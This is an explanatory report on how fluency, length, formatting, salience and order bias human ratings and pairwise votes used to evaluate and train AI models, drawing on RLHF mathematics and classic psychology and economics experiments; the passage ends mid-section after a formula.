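# How fluent tone, length and other salient features bias human ratings of AI model outputs

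## Human ratings and what makes one biased

A person rates an AI model's output by scoring, comparing or labelling text that a language model has written. Raters include crowdworkers, trained specialists and ordinary chatbot users. Developers use their ratings to compare models and to check whether the models' answers are safe. They also use ratings in training, above all in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards the responses people prefer. Many qualities people want from a model, such as helpfulness, have no automatic test, so a person has to read the answer and judge it.

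An answer's length, fluency, confidence or neat layout can sway a rater who is trying to judge something else, such as whether the answer is true. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Whether this influence counts as an error depends on what the rating is for and how informative the feature is.

### Three forms of rating

In an absolute rating, the rater scores one response on a scale. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The best-known collection of comparisons comes from Arena (originally Chatbot Arena), a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper by the platform's builders, announced the release of 100,000 votes. By August 2026, Arena had collected more than 7.9 million votes for text alone,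 across 394 models, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026).

An Arena voter can pick either model as the winner, declare a tie, or vote "both bad". *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which analyses these votes, counts a tie as half a win for each model and leaves out the "both bad" votes. The remaining data only record how the two answers compare, so a win doesn't indicate whether the winning answer was good.

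The third form is a label for a specific error or harm. For example, the rater marks whether a response contains a false claim or breaks a content policy. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) distinguish this safety and policy labelling from ranking responses, and note that the same workers may rotate between the two tasks.

Each form suits some uses better than others. Leaderboards mostly use comparisons, which people find easy to make. Safety evaluators need labels or harm scores because a comparison shows only which answer is less dangerous, not whether either is dangerous. Training can use scores or comparisons, but each requires different methods and data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that public datasets lacked matched data of both kinds, and it adds new comparisons for responses that already had scores. Evaluation and training can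 also overlap. LMArena (2026), the company behind Arena, stated in a funding announcement that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models. If so, votes cast on its website can influence later models.

### From comparisons to scores

A pile of votes is not yet a ranking. The usual way to get one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It gives each competitor a single number for strength and ties the chance of winning to the difference between two such numbers:

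$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two strengths. If they are equal, each side wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Analysts choose the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, which amounts to a logistic regression. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) notes that the World Chess Federation ranks players with the same model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists conditions for the method, including that the comparisons come from an unbiased sampling process and that chains of match-ups connect every model to every other. Analysts can also add terms for style to the formula.

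Arena scales its scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1. In the ranking for 9 to 15 November 2026, which ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces, the first model had 1526 points and the tenth had 1497. That 29-point gap means the first model would win about 54 of every 100 votes against the tenth. A habit among voters that shifts four votes in a hundred is therefore as large as the gap between first and tenth place.

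Comparisons also train reward models. A reward model is a model that learns to predict human ratings, and its scores then serve to train another model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes the recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. Developers first taught a base model to follow instructions, using about 10,000 examples. They then trained a reward model on comparisons of responses to some 33,000 prompts. Last, they adjusted the language model so that its responses earned higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula with one change: the number belongs to a single response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and no longer to a whole competitor. For each pair, training lowers the quantity

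$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $y^{+}$ the response the rater chose, $y^{-}$ the one the rater turned down, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points higher, this loss is 0.13; if it scores it 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores the other way.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from this that a reward model is a proxy, not an absolute measuring device. More important for rater bias, the loss has no term for whether an answer is true. If raters keep choosing the smoother of two answers, training lowers the loss by scoring smoother answers higher, whether or not they are right. Newer recipes rely less on this step. The book describes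 training for mathematics and similar tasks with rewards that a program can verify, but it also reports that the developers of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, brought back preference-based reward models in the final stage to polish general answers, which a program is least able to check.

### Error, noise and taste

In this report, a rater is biased when they give a feature more or less weight than it deserves as evidence, based on how much it should change their belief about the property they are judging. This definition assumes that there is a fact about that property which the rater can get right or wrong. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the same assumption in its work on systematic human error. It assumes that outputs have a true quality that someone could in theory know, even if the rater cannot see it immediately.

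Bias in this sense is different from disagreement. Ratings are also noisy, and one person's scores for the same exchange can vary widely. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines a public dataset in which some people scored the same exchange more than once. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In about a fifth of 683 pairs of near-identical items, the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

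Noise of this kind averages out as ratings accumulate, provided it has no direction. Suppose individual scores scatter by 20 points around the right value, and every rater adds 5 undeserved points for fluent prose. With 4 raters, the random error of the average is about 10 points, which makes the 5-point bias hard to detect. With 400 raters, the random error falls to 1 point, but the bias is still 5. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this argument about raters under strain. They argue that independent errors centred on a stable judgment fade with more data, while a persistent shift remains after averaging even if raters do not influence each other. Their paper does not test its hypothesis about strain, but the arithmetic applies to any habit that raters share.

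Random error in ratings can be hard to tell apart from bias. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent ones, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This does not prove that the lenient verdicts were wrong, because the dataset has no independent measure of harm, and a rater who puts nearly everything at the top of the scale has little room to be inconsistent. These raters also judged prompts, not model responses. Still, the finding is evidence against the assumption that errors in careless ratings cancel out.

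Whether a preference for clear prose biases a rating depends on what the rater is asked. If the question is which of two answers they would rather read, clarity is part of what makes an answer better, and giving it weight is no mistake. If the question is which answer is true, clarity should count only as far as it correlates with truth. Ghafouri and colleagues show how easily instructions blur this distinction. Raters who must pick the more "helpful" response may take the word to mean informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on, and each can apply their own reading with perfect consistency.

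Arena votes are preferences, and ITHome notes alongside its tables that the ranking reflects users' subjective preference, not an absolute test of ability. Problems arise when someone treats the ranking as evidence of accuracy, or when a voter prefers an answer because they wrongly believe it is correct. A vote alone doesn't show whether the voter held such a mistaken belief. In 2026 Arena added a separate factuality measure, which Mehr News reports extracts the checkable claims from a response and verifies them. This helps in assessing models, but it doesn't show why a particular voter chose an answer.

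### How much a feature should count

The standard measure of evidential value is the likelihood ratio. For fluency as a sign of correctness it is

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

and it works by multiplication: the odds that an answer is correct, after seeing that it is fluent, equal the odds beforehand times the likelihood ratio.

In an invented example, 80% of correct answers are fluent and 40% of wrong ones are, a ratio of 2. A rater who starts at even odds and knows nothing else should move to odds of 2 to 1 after reading a fluent answer, which is a 67% chance that it is correct. For a clumsy answer, the ratio is 20% to 60%, or one third, and the chance falls to 25%. This rater would be right to treat fluency as evidence of correctness.

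Now suppose 98% of correct answers and 97% of wrong ones are fluent, which is closer to what one would expect from a model that writes well on every subject. The ratio is 1.01, so the rater's belief that a fluent answer is correct should stay at about 50%. A rater who keeps the old rule will still feel 67% sure of every fluent answer, and nearly every answer is fluent. The rule was accurate before and is now wrong only because the answers changed.

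Put as a formula, if $w$ is the amount by which a feature shifts the rater's log-odds, the bias is

$$b = w - \ln LR$$

The old rule has a $w$ of 0.69, the new answers warrant 0.01, and the bias is 0.68. The bias can also be negative, as when a rater gives no weight to an informative feature. A feature with a likelihood ratio of 1 is non-diagnostic and should get no weight. Salience, or how strongly a feature draws attention, is a separate quantity, which the psychologist Amos Tversky linked in part to how well the feature classifies the objects being considered. The likelihood ratio also depends on what the rater already knows. A rater who has checked every claim in an answer learns nothing more about its truth from its fluency.

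Scientific writing provides a real example close to the invented case. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined preprints from three large repositories. Among papers without signs of AI assistance, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed venue. Among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. A feature that readers had some reason to trust was therefore misleading for one group of texts. However, the evidence is observational, publication is a rough measure of quality, detecting AI assistance from abstracts is error-prone, and complex language is not the same as fluent language.

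Evidence from a freelance job platform offers some hope that evaluators notice when good writing becomes a less reliable sign of effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models, applicants who put in more effort sent stronger written applications. With the platform's AI writing tool, applicants who put in more effort tended to send weaker ones, although applications were stronger on average at every level of effort. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that after the tool arrived on the same platform, the correlation between how closely a cover letter fitted the job and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 52%. Employers could not see which letters were written with the tool, and the correlation fell for letters written with and without it. The drop was larger among experienced employers, and employers gave more weight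 to applicants' past records.

So people can learn to discount a feature. But employers eventually see the work they paid for. A rater who picks the smoother of two answers may never find out which one was right, and without that feedback, little would correct the habit.

### Agreement and validity

Developers often judge the quality of ratings by how far the raters agree, and low agreement is a real warning. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three raters scored the output of eight systems. Their average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and the correlation between any two of them was about 0.17. Even that figure overstates their agreement, because correlation ignores differences in level. A rater who always gives two points more than a colleague correlates perfectly with that colleague but never gives the same score. Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement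 and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.014. The differences between systems appeared highly significant in one statistical test, but were not significant (p = 0.76) once the test allowed for the raters' disagreement about which systems were better.

High agreement shows that raters apply a rule consistently, not that the rule tracks the property they are supposed to judge. In *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, James (2026) gives several ways raters can agree without being accurate. Guidelines can be oversimplified or slanted. Tight deadlines push people towards the same superficial judgments. Experts with similar backgrounds can agree closely and amplify a bias they share. If ten raters always choose the more fluent of two answers, and fluency is unrelated to correctness, they agree every time. But when exactly one of the answers is correct, they choose it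 half the time, which is no better than chance.

Accuracy therefore has to be checked separately. *Play Favorites* (2025) used human scores as a reference for studying automated judges, and checked those scores in three ways. It planted deliberately damaged responses to catch inattentive raters, compared the scores on 210 random items with labels from a more expert team, and measured agreement, which was high, with all three raters giving the same score 81% of the time. Only the comparison with experts tests whether attentive, consistent raters were right, and if the experts share the raters' liking for polished prose, their labels will contain the same error. Some properties allow a firmer test. UK AISI gives the example of code, where a judge may be unable to tell from reading whether it will work. Running the code tests that directly, regardless of how well it reads.

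## What makes a feature salient

A feature's likelihood ratio determines how much weight it should get, but the weight people give it depends partly on its salience. An influential account of salience comes from research on how people judge similarity. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) proposed that people compare objects feature by feature and give more weight to more salient features. His experiments used faces, countries, vehicles and letters, and none involved rating a text, so the account applies to AI outputs only by extension.

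### The contrast model

Tversky pointed out that people's judgments of similarity break the rules that distances obey, which was a problem for most theories at the time because they treated objects as points in a space and similarity as closeness. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, yet when he asked 69 students which phrase they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse. Two points that lie close to a third also can't be far from each other. But Jamaica is like Cuba because they are neighbours, Cuba was like Russia because of its politics, and Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all.

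His alternative, the contrast model, describes each object as a set of features:

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

$S(a,b)$ is the similarity of object $a$ to object $b$. $A$ and $B$ are the limited lists of features that a person draws up for $a$ and $b$ to do the task. $A \cap B$ contains the features they share, $A - B$ those that only $a$ has, and $B - A$ those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures the salience of each set. The weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero or more and depend on the task. Shared features raise similarity, and features that belong to only one object lower it.

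Tversky and Gati note in *Studies of Similarity* that a toy train is quite similar to a real train, while a real train is less similar to a toy train. Suppose, with invented numbers, that their shared features have a salience of 5, the toy's unique features 1, and the real train's unique features 4. People focus on the object the question is about, so its unique features get more weight ($\alpha$, say 0.8) than the other object's ($\beta$, say 0.2). With $\theta$ at 1, the similarity of the toy to the real train is 5 − (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 4) = 3.4, and the similarity of the real train to the toy is 5 − (0.8 × 4) − (0.2 × 1) = 1.6.

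The wording of the question can also change how much weight people give each feature. Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. He asked another group which pair was more different, and 70% again chose the two Germanys. His explanation is that people know many things the Germanys share and many that set them apart, and that they give more weight to the shared features when judging similarity and to the distinguishing features when judging difference.

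The model also predicts similarity from features that people list. Forty students listed the features of 12 vehicles, and 48 others rated how similar the vehicles were. Counting shared and distinctive features gave a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. Weighting each feature by how many students mentioned it raised the correlation to 0.87. Tversky cautioned, though, that people may mention a feature often because it is easy to name, even if it has little effect on their judgment.

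### Intensity and diagnosticity

Tversky attributed a feature's salience to two kinds of factors. Intensive factors make the feature a stronger stimulus. His examples include the brightness of a light, the loudness of a tone, the size of a letter and the vividness of an image. Intensive factors stay much the same across contexts.

Tversky calls a feature diagnostic if it helps to classify the objects being considered, so how diagnostic it is depends on the set. The feature "real" doesn't help to classify a set of actual animals, because they all have it. If the set also includes a centaur, a mermaid and a phoenix, "real" distinguishes the actual animals from the imaginary ones.

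People often sort objects into groups to make them easier to handle, and they group similar things together. Tversky proposed that grouping also affects how similar things seem, because a feature becomes more salient once it is the basis for a group, and the objects that share it then seem more alike. Adding or replacing one object can change the groups, and so change how similar the other objects seem even though they have stayed the same.

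### The face and country experiments

To test this, Tversky drew two sets of four schematic faces. Each set had a neutral, a frowning and a smiling face, plus a fourth that was smiling in one set and frowning in the other. He asked 25 people per set to divide the faces into two pairs. When there were two smiling faces, people mostly paired those and put the neutral face with the frowning one. When there were two frowning faces, they mostly put the neutral face with the smiling one.

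Separate groups of 50 people then saw the neutral face at the top and picked which of the other three faces was most similar to it. The experiment with countries worked the same way, with 35 people in each group and 20 pairs of sets. In one pair, people chose the country most similar to Austria from Sweden, Hungary and either Poland or Norway.

| Target | Option that varied | Frowning face or Sweden | Smiling face or Hungary | Option that varied |
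|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral face | Second smiling face | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Neutral face | Second frowning face | 12% | 80% | 8% |
| Austria | Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Austria | Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Replacing one face cut the frowning face's share from 44% to 12% and nearly doubled the smiling face's share. Replacing Poland with Norway likewise changed Austria's closest match from Sweden to Hungary.

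The Austria sets are an unusually strong example, since the average shift across all 20 pairs of sets was only 9 percentage points. In another version, 33 people per group ranked the three countries. The average shift in first places was 11 points, but in the Austria sets Sweden's share moved by just 3 points and Hungary's by 15. In a few sets, a country's share moved in the opposite direction to the prediction. Tversky and Gati described the effects in their studies as "relatively small".

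In a further experiment, closer to the animal example, people rated the similarity of neighbouring countries on a 20-point scale. Some saw only European pairs, some only American pairs, and some a mixture. Continent distinguished the pairs only in the mixed lists, so sharing one should have made neighbours seem more alike there. Ratings were 0.57 points higher on average in the mixed lists, but nearly all of that came from the American pairs, which rose by about 1 point. The European pairs rose by 0.14 points on average, and half of them fell.

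### Split votes and replications

A simpler explanation for the shifts in choices may be that the added option splits the vote, an objection that Douglas Medin and colleagues raised in 1995 and that Evers and Lakens (2014) take up in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*. Suppose half of all people think a neutral face looks most like a frown, and half think it looks most like a smile. With one frowning face and two smiling ones, the frowning face gets 50% of the choices and the smiling faces divide the other 50%. With two frowning faces and one smiling one, the frowning faces divide their 50% instead, so the percentages change although nobody's sense of similarity has changed.

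Tversky's figures allow a rough check of whether split votes explain his results. In the worst case for his theory, everyone who picked the added face would otherwise have picked the other face with the same expression. Frowning faces together then get 44% in the first set and 20% in the second, so 24 points of the shift remain. For Austria, the same calculation compares Sweden's 49% with a combined 40% for Sweden and Norway, so only 9 of the original 35 points remain. Split votes could account for most of the Austria result, but not for the original result with faces.

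Evers and Lakens repeated both experiments, with their methods and analyses set in advance. Participants first chose the most similar option, as in the original experiments, and then ranked all three. The ranking avoids the problem of split votes because the analysis compares only two options, such as the frowning face and the original smiling face. An extra smiling face can take first place from the original one without affecting that comparison.

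| Stimuli and participants | Average shift in choices (points) | Shift in rankings (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 254 Dutch students | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Faces, 202 US online workers | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Countries, 198 Dutch participants | 7.8 | −1.2 |
| Countries, 201 US online workers | 4.4 | 1.2 |

A positive number means a shift in the direction Tversky predicted. The combined choices replicated his pattern, but with a much smaller effect of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.43). In the rankings, the combined effect was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.25), so there was no clear sign of an effect once split votes were removed as a factor.

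Separate groups of participants still sorted the items much as Tversky expected. Around 80% of the Dutch students who grouped the faces paired them in the predicted way, and the pairing flipped when the fourth face changed. So the fourth face changed which features people used for sorting, but it did not reliably change how similar the other faces looked to the students who judged similarity.

Evers and Lakens could not explain why the online workers who judged faces were the exception. They suggest that the result could be a false positive, or that the effect might occur only when people can see the relevant features, such as a drawn mouth, not when they must recall facts about countries. The Dutch students saw the same drawings and showed no effect, which counts against the second suggestion. The confidence interval still allows for a small effect, and in an earlier experiment with geometric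 shapes, which also used rankings, people favoured the option Tversky's theory predicts in 55% of trials, where chance would give 50%.

### Salience as informativeness

If context does change which features count, grouping may not be the reason. *Similarity in context* (Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt, 1997) describes an experiment designed to separate grouping from other explanations. Students saw a target and three options, some of them faces. Two options, A and C, were about equally similar to the target, and each matched it on one feature. The third, B, was a poor match that people chose less than 1% of the time. It was included to change which features were common among the options.

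On some trials, A and B shared a feature that the target lacked, such as a smile. Tversky's theory predicts that A should lose votes on these trials, because people would group the two smiling faces together and leave C with the target. A instead got slightly more votes than C (50.2% to 49.0%), though the difference was reliable only after the researchers combined the results with those of a repeat experiment. On other trials, A and B shared a feature that the target also had, such as its eyes. Here A got fewer votes than C (48.5% to 50.8%), although the theory, if anything, predicts that it should get more. B's 0.7% of the votes would explain less than a third of this gap even if they had all come from A.

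The results fit better with the idea that people give more weight to whatever distinguishes the options. If A and B have the same eyes but all three mouths differ, the mouth is more useful for telling the faces apart, so people give it more weight, which favors C, whose mouth matches the target's. Goldstone and colleagues could not rule out a closely related explanation, that a particular feature counts for more when it is rare in the set.

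This idea can be put in Bayesian terms, by asking how much a feature reduces uncertainty about which option someone is looking at. The formula for that uncertainty, in bits, is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$. With three equally likely faces, it is 1.58 bits. If all the mouths differ, seeing the mouth identifies the face and removes the whole 1.58 bits. If two faces share the same eyes, seeing the eyes removes 0.92 bits on average, because a third of the time it settles the matter and two thirds of the time it leaves two candidates. On this reading, the mouth is more salient because it carries more information. Goldstone and colleagues did not calculate bits, and the reading predicts the direction of their results much better than the size: the mouth is far more informative than the eyes, but choices moved by only one to three percentage points.

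Their other experiments support the same idea. In one, 58 students judged which of two wedge-shaped figures was more like a target. One figure was slightly closer to the target on two dimensions, such as size and colour, while the other was much closer on a third, such as angle. Students chose the figure with the one large advantage 61% of the time. Across three figures, 25 students made circular choices, preferring B to A, C to B, and A to C, compared with about 7 expected by chance. Such a circle requires the weight to shift to whichever dimension separates the current pair most, so no fixed set of weights can produce it. The researchers had adjusted the figures so that each student found the three dimensions about equally salient, and a pilot without that adjustment found no such circles.

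Another experiment showed that people overlook a feature until they see it vary. Participants rated how similar one shape was to each of two others, using a 550-point scale. Both of the others differed from it in orientation, but one had lines of the same thickness and the other had thicker lines. When both pairs were on the screen together, people rated the pair with matching thickness as clearly more similar, by 274 to 224. When they saw only one pair at a time, the ratings were 265 and 259, which is no reliable difference.

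### Two model responses

A pairwise comparison of AI outputs has the same basic structure as Tversky's experiments, since a rater sees a small set of objects and must find some way to tell them apart. But his theory concerns similarity rather than quality, and he made no claim about AI outputs.

Suppose a user asks how to store insulin, and two models give the same correct advice, one as a bulleted list and the other as a paragraph. Both responses are accurate, so accuracy can't distinguish them, just as "real" can't distinguish between actual animals. The bullets do distinguish them, which makes the bullets diagnostic in Tversky's sense, but they have no bearing on which response is more accurate. A rater asked to compare the responses for accuracy should rate them as tied.

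Raters can also choose by formatting when one response is wrong. Whenever only one answer in a pair has bullets, a rater can pick that one. But if accurate and inaccurate answers use bullets equally often, this rule finds the accurate answer no more often than chance, as with the raters who always chose the more fluent answer.

Now suppose that 70% of accurate answers and 50% of inaccurate ones use bullets, and that one of each is paired at random. Only the accurate answer has bullets in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of pairs, and only the inaccurate one does in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. When just one answer has bullets, it is therefore the accurate one 70% of the time. Bullets distinguish the answers in the same share of pairs as before, but they are now evidence of accuracy. Diagnosticity in Tversky's sense depends on the objects in front of the rater, while evidential value depends on how the feature correlates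 with accuracy across answers in general. A feature with a likelihood ratio of 1 can therefore be "non-diagnostic" as evidence and still be diagnostic in Tversky's sense.

The opposite case matters more for safety. If both responses recommend the same dangerous dose, the dose is strong evidence that both are unsafe, but it doesn't distinguish them. A rater who attends mainly to differences could end up comparing only tone and layout. The experiment with line thickness suggests how this might happen, although a dangerous dose, unlike a line of ordinary thickness, would alarm anyone who recognised it.

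Diagnosticity alone can't explain why a rater would notice bullets and miss a factual error that appears in only one response. With just two responses, any difference separates them, and a wrong date does so as completely as a change of layout. Intensity might explain it, because anyone can see a list at a glance, while a wrong date looks just like a right one to a rater who doesn't know the answer. The size of the difference may matter too. If the wedge experiment carries over to text, a rater comparing two answers of nearly equal clarity and very unequal length would give length extra weight. Tversky also defined diagnostic value partly by how important a classification is, so his account allows for a rater who cares about accuracy and looks for it.

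The contrast model also does not predict which response raters will prefer. In the formula, bullets that appear in only one response only make the two less similar. The experiments on faces and countries did not measure preferences, so they do not show whether raters reward or punish that difference.

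## How the alternatives and the task change what raters weigh

Research on evaluation and choice examines how people decide which of several options is better, as raters of AI outputs usually must. Much of it is about shoppers choosing consumer goods, so it shows how the alternatives and the task can change how much weight people give a feature, but not how large these effects are among raters.

### Judging one response or two

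People sometimes prefer one option when they see two together and the other when they see each alone. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, traced this reversal to attributes that are hard to evaluate, meaning that people who see a value on its own have little idea whether it is good or bad. Such an attribute barely affects how people judge a single option, but it gains weight when they can compare two.

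In one of his experiments, 202 students stated how much they would pay for CD changers, which are players that hold several discs. One held 5 discs and had a sound distortion of 0.003%. The other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. Hsee told everyone that less distortion means better sound, but few students would know whether 0.01% was a good figure. Some students priced both players and others priced only one. He also told some of them that most players range from 0.002% to 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

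| What students knew and saw | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| No range, both players | $228 | $204 |
| No range, one player | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, both players | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, one player | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, students who saw both players offered more for the one with better sound, while students who saw only one offered more if it was the one with larger capacity. With the range, both groups offered more for the player with better sound.

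Such background knowledge had a large effect in another experiment in the review, in which 294 students rated a university applicant who had scored between 1,100 and 1,400 on an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing else about the exam gave the applicant an average rating of 5.1 with the lowest score and 5.8 with the highest, on a scale from 0 to 10. Among students who knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3.

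If the hypothesis holds for AI outputs, neither form of rating is better in general. Prose style is easy to judge in a single response because readers can compare it with many other texts they remember. Completeness is probably harder. Someone who reads one answer about a drug's side effects may not notice that it omits two of them, but a second answer that lists them makes the gap obvious. It also makes the difference in length obvious. Seeing two responses could therefore lead raters to give more weight to completeness, which deserves more, but also to length, which deserves none.

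Accuracy fits the hypothesis less well. Hsee's students could read the distortion figure and knew that lower was better, whereas a rater has to work out how accurate an answer's claims are. A second answer helps if it contradicts the first, because the rater then knows that at least one is wrong and has a reason to check. Hsee and colleagues also distinguish an attribute from its proxy, such as health from cholesterol level, and note that the proxy may be easier or harder to evaluate than the attribute. For a rater without specialist knowledge, fluency may be a proxy for accuracy that is easy to judge.

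Visible flaws are also easy to judge without a comparison. Hsee (1998) found that people valued a set of 24 intact dishes above a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. This happened only when they judged each set separately. By analogy, a rater who scores one response at a time might penalise a long answer for a clumsy paragraph that a shorter answer lacks.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) offers some direct evidence from people who evaluate model outputs. It describes pairs of responses for which annotators' scores and rankings disagreed. For one pair, the annotators who ranked the responses favoured the denser answer and found the other dull. For another, they called the rejected answer "a bit unnatural" compared with the chosen one. When the responses were short and simple, the annotators who scored and those who ranked gave similar explanations, saying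 that one answer was correct and the other was not.

The paper attributes the disagreements to the format, and its examples fit the idea that comparison draws attention to style. However, these are a few selected cases, and the two formats differ in the question as well as the number of responses shown, since raters give a score in one and make a choice in the other. Changing the question can reverse preferences by itself. For example, people may choose one gamble over another yet set a higher price on the one they rejected. Hsee avoided this problem by asking for a price in every condition. In a similar test, raters would score responses on the same scale, both alone and in pairs.

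Absolute ratings can also involve some comparison. Hsee and colleagues point out that people who evaluate options one after another can remember the earlier ones. A crowdworker who has just scored 30 responses can do the same.

### The salience theory of choice

Hsee's hypothesis concerns which attributes people can judge. Three economists, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, offer a theory about which attributes stand out once people know their values. They propose that people compare each option with the average of the options available and give extra weight to whichever attribute differs most from that average. One formula they use for salience is

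$$\text{salience} = \frac{|a - m|}{a + m}$$

where $a$ is an option's value on an attribute and $m$ is the average value in the choice set. Salience grows as a value moves away from the average. It shrinks if every value rises by the same amount, because a fixed difference is less noticeable between large quantities than between small ones.

In the theory, salience then changes the weight a buyer gives each attribute. Without distortion, a buyer values a good at its quality minus its price, both in dollars. A buyer who focuses on the salient attribute multiplies it by $2/(1+\delta)$ and the other by $2\delta/(1+\delta)$, where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller $\delta$ means a stronger distortion.

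In the paper's example, a shop sells a French wine for $20 and an Australian wine for $10. A buyer values them at $30 and $20, so each is worth $10 more than it costs. The average quality is 25 and the average price is 15. For the French wine, quality has a salience of 5/55 = 0.09 and price has a salience of 5/35 = 0.14, so price is more salient. Price is also more salient for the Australian wine. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the French wine's net value to the buyer is (0.67 × 30) − (1.33 × 20) = −6.7 and the Australian wine's is 0, so the buyer chooses the Australian wine.

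When a restaurant charges $40 more for each wine, the salience of the French wine's price drops to 5/115 = 0.04. Quality now stands out more than price for both wines, so the buyer picks the French one, even though the wines still differ by $10 in quality and $10 in price.

Now suppose that a rater has to choose between two answers, each of which makes ten claims. The numbers are invented.

| | Response A | Response B | Average |
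|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 150 | 450 | 300 |
| Correct claims | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Salience of length | 0.33 | 0.20 | |
| Salience of accuracy | 0.06 | 0.07 | |

Length stands out for both responses, so according to the theory the rater would give it too much weight relative to accuracy. This illustrates the theory and is not a finding about raters.

The result also depends on whether the rater counts correct claims or mistakes. A has 1 mistake and B has 3, for an average of 2, so the salience of accuracy becomes 0.33 for A and 0.20 for B, exactly the same as for length. The formula gives the same result in dollars and in cents, but it doesn't determine whether a rater sees an answer as 90% right or as containing one mistake.

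The theory also assumes that people want higher quality and a lower price, but raters may like or dislike long answers, and the formula alone does not predict which. It further assumes that people know each option's quality. If a rater misses all the errors, both responses appear to have ten correct claims, and accuracy has a salience of zero.

### Added options and order

A decoy is an option that changes how people choose between the others, usually without attracting many choices itself. Bordalo and colleagues explain it with the same wines. Suppose the shop adds a third wine that is worth $30 and costs $30. The average price rises to $20, the same as the French wine's price, which therefore no longer stands out. The French wine's quality is still above the new average of 26.7. The buyer who chose the Australian wine now chooses the French one, although neither wine has changed.

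The theory also implies that decoys mostly help expensive, high-quality goods. Bordalo and colleagues cite a survey by Heath and Chatterjee, who found this asymmetry in studies of consumers. But decoys need not work through attention. Other economists argue that buyers learn about the quality of the other products from the added one, so changing their minds may be reasonable. The same could be true of text. If a third response gives the same date as the first, that is some evidence for the date, unless both contain the same copied error.

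Adding a third response to the invented example shows how a decoy might mislead a rater. Response C has 750 words and only 2 correct claims. The average length is now 450 words, the same as B's, and the average number of correct claims is 6. B's length has a salience of 0 and its accuracy has a salience of 0.08, so B stands out for its above-average accuracy, even though three of its ten claims are wrong.

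An Arena voter sees only two answers, so a decoy could influence the vote only through memory. Bordalo and colleagues extend their theory this way, letting people compare a price with the one they expected. Someone used to long answers might likewise find a short one striking, but this extrapolates from prices to text.

Order can influence a choice even when the options are identical. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that survey respondents can also favour the first or last option on a list, depending on the task.

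The measurements described here for model outputs come from automated judges. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that a language model's choices agreed with human preferences 63.0% of the time when the response people preferred came first, and 69.3% when it came second. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), such order effects are strongest when the responses are close in quality. People may behave differently, partly because they can look back and forth between two responses on screen.

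If raters do favour a position, analysts can add a term for it to the Bradley-Terry model, as *DIAL* (2026) notes. When A comes first, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma)}}$$

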